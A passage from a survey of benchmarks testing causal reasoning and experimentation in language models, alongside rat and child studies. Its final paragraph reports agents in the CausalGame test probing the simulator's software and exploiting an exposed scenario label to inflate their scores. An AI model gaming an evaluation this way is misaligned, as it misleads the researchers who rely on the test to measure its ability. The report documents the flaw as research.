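Real causal questions are often much vaguer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 marked the answers. Half of each score was the share of the answer's causal links that its text explicitly supported. The other half measured how well the answer met a list of requirements, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus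 4.7 with 59.1. Four other models scored between 52 and 56.

Unsupported links were the most common fault in every model's weak answers. Many weak answers also drifted back towards the real world, although GPT-5.5's did so much less often (14.5%, against 30% to 39% for the others). Both faults weaken an explanation, but the test can't establish whether the predictions are true, because nobody knows what a world without smartphones would look like. The marks for supported links depend on how clearly and completely an answer explains its steps, whether or not its prediction is true. The overall marks agreed fairly well with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the judges).

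*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design a study. For each of 744 published social science papers, models are given a description of the policy and the aim of the research, and must choose a method, variables, assumptions and checks. One common design is difference-in-differences. If output grows by 5% in regions that get a tax cut and by 3% in regions that don't, this design attributes the extra two percentage points to the cut, assuming all the regions would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

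GPT-5.1 did best, with a score of 0.578 out of 1, but it chose the same statistical model as the published study only 49.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 is several versions older than the models in the CLadder test, so the best score a current model could get is unknown. Matching the study is an imperfect measure of skill, because another design may be equally good and the model may have remembered the paper. Choosing a good design is also easier than carrying it out, which requires a model to gather its own evidence.

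### Arithmetic, consistency and code

A model can handle an intervention correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, try to separate these abilities with a test called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, answers it again after a change, and answers it a third time after undoing the change. For example, if a baker sells 12 loaves at £3, she takes £36. At £4 she would have taken £48, and with the price back at £3 the answer should be £36 again. A model that calculates 12 × 3 as 38 both times still passes, because it handled the change and its reversal consistently.

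Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most models were correct more often than consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. On questions about short Python programs, the models were generally consistent more often than correct.

A model can easily pass the test for the wrong reason, because it writes all three answers in one text and can copy the first into the third. The test doesn't check the middle answer, so a model that answered £50 for the higher price would also pass. Lin and colleagues, who use the test as a training reward, acknowledge the danger of copying and suggest generating the three answers separately where copying matters. A failure isn't conclusive either, since the model may have made a mistake in one of the multiplications.

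Letting the model write and run code is a more direct way to remove arithmetic errors. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) compares direct answers with code-assisted ones on statistical traps such as Simpson's paradox and selection bias. It reports significant limitations in models from early 2025, but these results are too old to establish how current models would perform.

A model that writes code to answer a causal question still has to choose what to adjust for. For the hospital's drug, a program that compares the raw recovery rates gives a drop of 28.5 percentage points in recovery, while one that adjusts for severity gives a rise of 17.5. Both programs run without errors, so running them doesn't reveal which is right. A model could get this case right by always adjusting for every column in the data, so a test also needs cases where adjusting is wrong, such as the version in which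 doctors recorded severity a week after treatment and the drug made people ill.

### Training on simulators

Code can also supply the correct answer to every question, which causal training data usually lack. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Running the programs gives the answers to questions about interventions and, through the three-step computation, about counterfactuals. The programs used for training had meaningless four-letter variable names, so remembered facts were no help.

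Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on its own correct solutions. The training started with programs of two variables and moved on to programs of four, six and eight. This progression worked better than training only on easy programs or only on hard ones. The table shows the share of new questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
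|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The gain on medical programs is more interesting because the training included none. The model also improved on questions in ordinary prose, although it had trained only on code. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned about as much from simulators it wrote itself as from GPT-5's. These results suggest that the training taught a fairly general skill, though the smaller gain on medical programs shows that the skill didn't transfer completely.

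GPT-5.5's scores are far below the maximum, but the marking is strict. For an intervention, the model has to give the value of every variable, not just the one of interest. A model that got each of ten variables right 92% of the time, independently, would answer only 43% of such questions correctly. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 misunderstands interventions. A model that could run Python would only need to change a line and run the program. The marking of counterfactual answers is lenient in one respect, because if several hidden values fit what happened, an answer counts as correct when it matches the result for any of them.

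A model trained on the simulators learns to work out consequences from equations it is given. More practice with four-letter variables won't establish whether those equations describe a real tumour or drug.

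## Tests in which the subject must experiment

Finding out which equations describe a real tumour or drug usually requires experiments. The experimenter has to choose what to change, remember the results, and distinguish events the experiment caused from events that merely happened. Psychologists studied this last ability in rats long before anyone tested language models as experimenters.

### Rats that make their own tone

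In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell et al. (2006) showed rats a light that came before a tone on some trials and before sugar water on others, but the tone and sugar water never came together. The researchers then put a lever into the cages. Some rats produced the tone whenever they pressed the lever. Each of them had a partner in a neighbouring cage that heard the tone at the same moments, regardless of what the partner did. The partners tended to poke their noses into the feeder when the tone sounded, but the rats that produced the tone themselves did so less.

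The light corresponds to the air pressure in the barometer example, the tone to the barometer and the food to the storm. The graph is tone ← light → food, and pressing the lever is like pushing the barometer's needle. Suppose the light comes on in a tenth of all periods. The tone and the food each follow it half the time, independently, and normally nothing else makes the tone. A rat that hears the tone can infer that the light came on, even if it didn't see it, so the chance of food is 50%. A rat that makes the tone by pressing the lever learns nothing about the light, so the chance of food is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) compares this to a doorbell, whose chime is not evidence of a visitor if you pressed the button yourself.

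Leising, Wong and colleagues (2008) note in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* that a rat that had only learned to associate the tone with food should react the same way however the tone came about. The 2006 experiments also included cases where rats should expect food as much after making a sound as after hearing it. The rats had learned that a noise came together with sugar water, and they nosed the feeder about equally whether they heard the noise or made it. Other rats learned that the tone came before the light and the light before the food. When food was due, they too responded equally whether they had heard the tone or made it. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that the associative theories of the day couldn't explain the results.

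A simpler explanation is that a rat pressing a lever can't have its nose in the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had considered this, and replied that rats pressing for the noise did both. But Dominic Dwyer and colleagues repeated the work in 2009 and, according to Bowers and Timberlake, found that sounds the rats triggered themselves reduced nosing in the feeder in the comparison cases too. Munir Kutlu and Nestor Schmajuk later showed that an associative model could produce the original result if the rats learned that pressing the lever meant no food.

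Bowers and Timberlake repeated the main comparison with 20 rats and recorded their behaviour continuously. As before, rats that produced the tone nosed the feeder less during the tone than their partners did. But in the ten seconds before the tone, they had nosed it more than their partners, by almost as much. A hungry rat first searches likely places for food, then grabs and bites small objects as if they were prey. On this account, a rat presses the lever late in that sequence, when it has just finished with the feeder, while its partner may hear the tone at any stage. The partners also sometimes touched their own lever, which produced no sound, and their nosing rose and fell around those touches in much the same way.

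If that is right, the rat's feeding state is a hidden common cause of when the tone sounds and where the rat puts its nose, so pressing the lever is not an intervention in Woodward's sense.

Bowers and Timberlake also object that the rats could see the light was off during the test. If the light is the only link between tone and food, an animal that knows it is off shouldn't expect food from the tone, whoever makes it. Who makes the tone should still matter if the rats had instead learned that some unseen cause produced the light, the tone and the food. The objection is weaker for the experiment with the chain, because Blaisdell and colleagues had taken the bulb out of the cage. Three groups of researchers have found that rats look for food less after making the tone, so the effect seems real, but it is weak evidence that rats distinguish seeing from doing. Bowers and Timberlake add that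 rejecting one theory of how rats reason about causes doesn't show that rats can't reason about causes.

### Which objects work the machine

Children have also taken tests in which they must work out the causes. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up when somebody puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes the two usual rules. Under the disjunctive rule one blicket is enough, and under the conjunctive rule the machine needs at least two.

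Suppose objects A and B are on the machine together and it lights up. There are four possible explanations: only A is a blicket, only B is a blicket, both are blickets and either one is enough to light the machine, or both are blickets and the machine needs both. Repeated demonstrations of A and B together don't rule out any of these. The subject can find the right explanation by trying each object alone, because each explanation predicts a different pair of results.

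Christopher Lucas and colleagues reported in 2014 that children learned both rules equally well from demonstrations, while adults often missed the conjunctive one. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that adults do much better when they choose the tests themselves, solving conjunctive problems with a few very informative tests. Young children also explore sensibly on their own. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children took about 12 actions on a virtual detector under either rule. *Preschool children learn causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, 2007) found that preschoolers can even use interventions to tell a causal chain from a common cause.

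In 2025 GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the task and let the models choose the tests. The models usually recognised the disjunctive rule but struggled with the conjunctive one, much as adults had. Later models may not have this weakness, since the agents in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) got both rules right in every run. The researchers therefore used those rules only as a baseline.

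A subject can still waste its tests by choosing ones that its current guess is bound to pass. If only A is a blicket but a model thinks the machine needs both A and B, every test with both objects will seem to confirm the guess, while testing A alone would refute it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this habit by comparing how often a model runs tests that fit its current guess with how often it runs tests that don't.

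### A failing greenhouse

A subject can try every combination of two or three objects, but a greenhouse or a factory has too many controls for that. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests how language-model agents handle this difficulty. In the main part, ACED-Repair, the output of a production system has dropped. The agent gets a written report on about 25 controls it can set and 26 quantities it can measure. It has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. It can record 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, and it can analyse the data in Python.

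A hidden structural causal model determines every result. The systems come from ten fields, such as fermentation, data centres and clinical care, but Chen and colleagues assigned the causal role of each control at random. An agent that knows a lot about greenhouses therefore can't guess the answer and has to experiment.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day, although the best frequency is 25.6. The wrong frequency stops the plants from taking up micronutrients, which damages the leaves and cuts the yield. The agent can't observe the shortage, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, a marker of it. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield if the dose is too high. Soil moisture and the temperature among the leaves correlate with yield only because all three depend on the unit's planting batch, which nobody recorded.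 Irrigating 25.6 times a day raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

Each system has one of nine causal structures, and this greenhouse is an example of "instrument only". The last three columns of the table give the percentage of systems for which each model recommended a working fix.

| Structure | Why correlations mislead | What works | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
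|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A mere correlate of the outcome looks like its cause | Change the setting further upstream | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | The records leave out some of the cases | Compare experiments, not records | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Move the control the other way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting affects it | Find that setting and the right dose | 65 | 83 | 61 |
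| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | Ignore that control | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | The effect reverses beyond the best dose | Try doses on both sides of it | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | The loss has two unrelated sources | Repair each of them | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Neither control does much by itself | Use the two together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
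| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treat by subgroup, and fix a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for Opus come from 60 systems of each kind. The GPT models tried only six of each kind, with three attempts per system, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts, and small differences between their scores mean little.

### Scoring the fix and the explanation

Chen and colleagues grade a fix by simulating it on the hidden model. If U is the average value of the true objective, the score is

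(U with the recommended fix − U with no fix) / (U with the best fix − U with no fix)

A harmful fix scores 0, and the agent needs at least 0.9 to pass. If the yield figures above are the true objective, a setting that raised the yield to 950 would score 260 / 350 = 0.74 and fail. The agent would have to reach at least 1,005, so it must find both the right control and roughly the right dose.

The agent also has to explain the failure. It names the marker of the hidden cause, lists the quantities that correlate with the outcome without causing it, and gives the direction of each lever's effect, where a lever is a control that acts on the cause. The explanation score is the average over these items, and the pass mark is 0.8. In the greenhouse, which has three items, an agent that names the marker and the direction correctly but spots only one of the two misleading correlates scores (1 + 1 +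 0.5) / 3 = 0.83 and passes. An agent that gets only the marker wrong scores 0.67 and fails.

GPT-6 Astra passed both parts in 43% of the 54 systems in the shared test set, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were each below 4%.

The results differ greatly when the researchers specify what to find out. In the other part of the test, ACED-Query, the agent can still sample data and run experiments, but it answers a specific question, such as whether one variable affects another. On the simplest yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models got at least 96% right with at least one agent design. Skill at answering questions was a poor guide to skill at repairing systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90% even on a harder set of questions that included choosing safe treatments, but it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs,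 never scored above 77% on that harder set.

### A script that ranks and tests

A short script did nearly as well as Astra at finding fixes. It records one batch of units and ranks the settings by how strongly they correlate with the outcome. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the one or two most effective. It fixed 51% of the systems in the shared test set, while Astra averaged 53%, a difference of about one system. Choosing controls and doses at random fixed 13%.

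This is possible even though Chen and colleagues designed every structure to defeat a fix based on correlations, because the script uses correlations only to decide what to test. In a confounded reversal, for example, the correlation points the wrong way, but the script tries both directions and keeps the better one. Testing 25 controls one at a time in both directions would take 50 experiments, so a rough guide to which to test first is useful even when it is often misleading.

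Like a model-free agent, the script can find what works without a causal graph. But it described the mechanism poorly and never solved a system with competing causes or a hidden subtype. Those systems require several changes at once, and 25 controls form 300 pairs before counting different doses. The script also had an advantage over the agents because it kept every measurement in memory.

### Where the investigations stop

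Chen and colleagues could use the hidden model to grade any experiment as if it were the final answer, which let them trace how far each investigation got. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of systems in which each model reached each point in its first run.

| Model | Tested a true lever by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
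|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Astra and Sol nearly always found a true lever and moved it the right way. Their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose, which looks like a failure of search. Opus more often went wrong earlier. In 41% of systems it never tested a true lever by itself, and in another 15% it didn't test the levers in the direction that helps. Trusting a confounded correlation would produce that second mistake, so of the mistakes in the trace before the final answer, it is the most likely to be an error of causal reasoning.

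Across all the models, an agent that had run a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time. Only 55% of the working fixes came with an adequate explanation, and for Opus the share was less than half. The agents whose explanations were inadequate had found a change that worked but had misidentified the marker, the misleading correlates or the direction of an effect.

Limited memory accounts for some of the failures. In the standard test, the agent sees only the latest result and its own notes from the previous turn, although it can reload older data with code. When Chen and colleagues supplied the full history, Astra's pass rate on both parts rose from 41% to 56% of systems, and its rate of working fixes rose from 50% to 65%, well above the script's. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B went from 4% to 19% on both parts. Opus's rate of working fixes rose from 39% to 52%, but its pass rate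 on both parts rose only from 17% to 19%, so its poor explanations don't seem to be due to forgetting.

Sol's score didn't change with the full history, but it fell from 43% to 22% when Chen and colleagues reran the same test. Astra's three ordinary runs gave 41%, 48% and 39%, so some of its 15-point gain could be luck.

Opus also did better with more experiments. With 30 experiments instead of 15, it passed both parts in 30% of systems. With eight, its rate of working fixes fell from 39% to 26%.

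The trace still can't establish why an agent stopped where it did. Suppose an agent in the greenhouse only ever lowers the irrigation. It may have believed a confounded correlation, misread a noisy comparison, or spent its experiments elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say that separating causal reasoning, statistical inference and search would require further controlled experiments. They also leave out systems that change over time and inaccurate instruments. Because they scrambled the causal roles, the results don't show how well an agent would do where its knowledge helps. A real grower, for example, would probably check the irrigation early. Chen and colleagues propose adding systems in which such knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

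### Giving the agent its evidence

In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an agent has a budget for observations and experiments and must find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. To separate interpreting evidence from collecting it, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of good experiments.

An agent can't tell whether one variable directly affects another just by changing the first and watching the second. If a heater warms a room and the warmth makes bread rise, turning up the heater makes the bread rise even though the heater has no direct effect on the dough. To find out that the effect is indirect, the agent has to change the heater while holding the temperature fixed. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment, and it relies on much the same principle that Schulz studied in preschool children.

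When Liu and colleagues gave Sonnet the results of controlled experiments on every candidate cause, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. It did so in only 9 of the 15 when the experiments had left the other variables free. When Sonnet chose its own experiments, it rarely ran controlled ones, even when the researchers showed it the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more candidates rather than testing them better.

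Written instructions can easily supply part of the skill. When given a five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment began to run several per task. They then found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra got 100% without the procedure. Liu and colleagues also tested models that ACED doesn't cover, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the effects were curves instead of straight lines, Astra's estimates were the most accurate, and Fable's were slightly less accurate.

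In the main count, 94% of the errors came from the design of the experiments, but that figure depends heavily on the counting rule, which ignores any evidence in the agent's passive observations. Liu and colleagues recounted the errors, treating agents as having enough evidence whenever a regression on the observations they had already collected would have given the answer. The share due to missing or inadequate evidence then fell to 31%, and in 65% of cases the agent had the evidence but hadn't drawn the answer from it. Most of the errors came from Sonnet 4.6 alone.

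This test has no hidden causes, so adjusting for the recorded variables is enough to find the direct effects. A script that only made this adjustment found the right causes in all 300 trials at the standard budget, while six models combined found them in 16 of 48 trials with at least as large a budget. An agent that did as well as the script might still fail on a problem like the clerk's, where the common cause is unrecorded.

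Classical methods also did better than language models in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026). On a scale where 100% means a perfectly recovered graph, an algorithm from the 1990s with a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly less than random graphs. Deb and colleagues treat these results mainly as a check on their benchmark, since random graphs shouldn't score so well.

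### Right answers from the wrong graph

Scoring only an agent's predictions would miss most of these failures. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, the agent studies an imaginary crystal. It can read earlier measurements and change some of the crystal's properties, and it then has to predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal governed by the same equations. It also writes down the causal graph, which Yang and colleagues compare with the true one. With six variables, GPT-5.2 got these results:

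| Evidence | Correct predictions | Graph score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent can see the second crystal's other properties, and nobody changes them after it has made its prediction, so it needs only the equation for frequency to predict correctly. The graph score also counts the arrows among the other properties. An agent can therefore predict nearly every frequency and still be wrong about whether a crystal's temperature affects its conductivity or the other way around. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a set of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own, its correct predictions with four variables rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse.

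Agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of their experiments unused whether they succeeded or failed. Those that failed often submitted equations that contradicted data they already had. Having GPT-5-mini check its equations against its data before answering raised its correct predictions from 48% to 60%. These models are several versions old, so current ones may do better.

### Drones that came back

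NewtonBench, another test of this kind, has agents experiment in simulated worlds to recover physical laws. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausalGame* that it and similar tests leave out the hidden causes and selective records that make real data misleading. Their test includes both. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, and can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. The agent sees the damage only on drones that return.

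In some versions, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose storms break half of all antennas, and 80% of drones with a broken antenna survive but only 40% of the others do. Overall, 60% survive, and two thirds of the survivors have a broken antenna. An agent that sees this damage among the survivors may decide to protect the antenna. If protection reduces the share of antennas that break to 10%, survival falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 44%.

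None of the 30 models reasoned reliably about such cases. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, kept 68% of its drones alive, while the best possible designs would have saved 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the written report, though some of the designs were good. As with ACED's script, trial and error can find a design that works without revealing why it works. Opus 4.5 is much older than the Claude model in ACED, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

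Some agents raised their scores by experimenting on the simulator's software instead of the drones. They probed the software and identified the hidden scenario from a label that the researchers had left exposed. Survival in those trials rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points before the researchers fixed the flaw.
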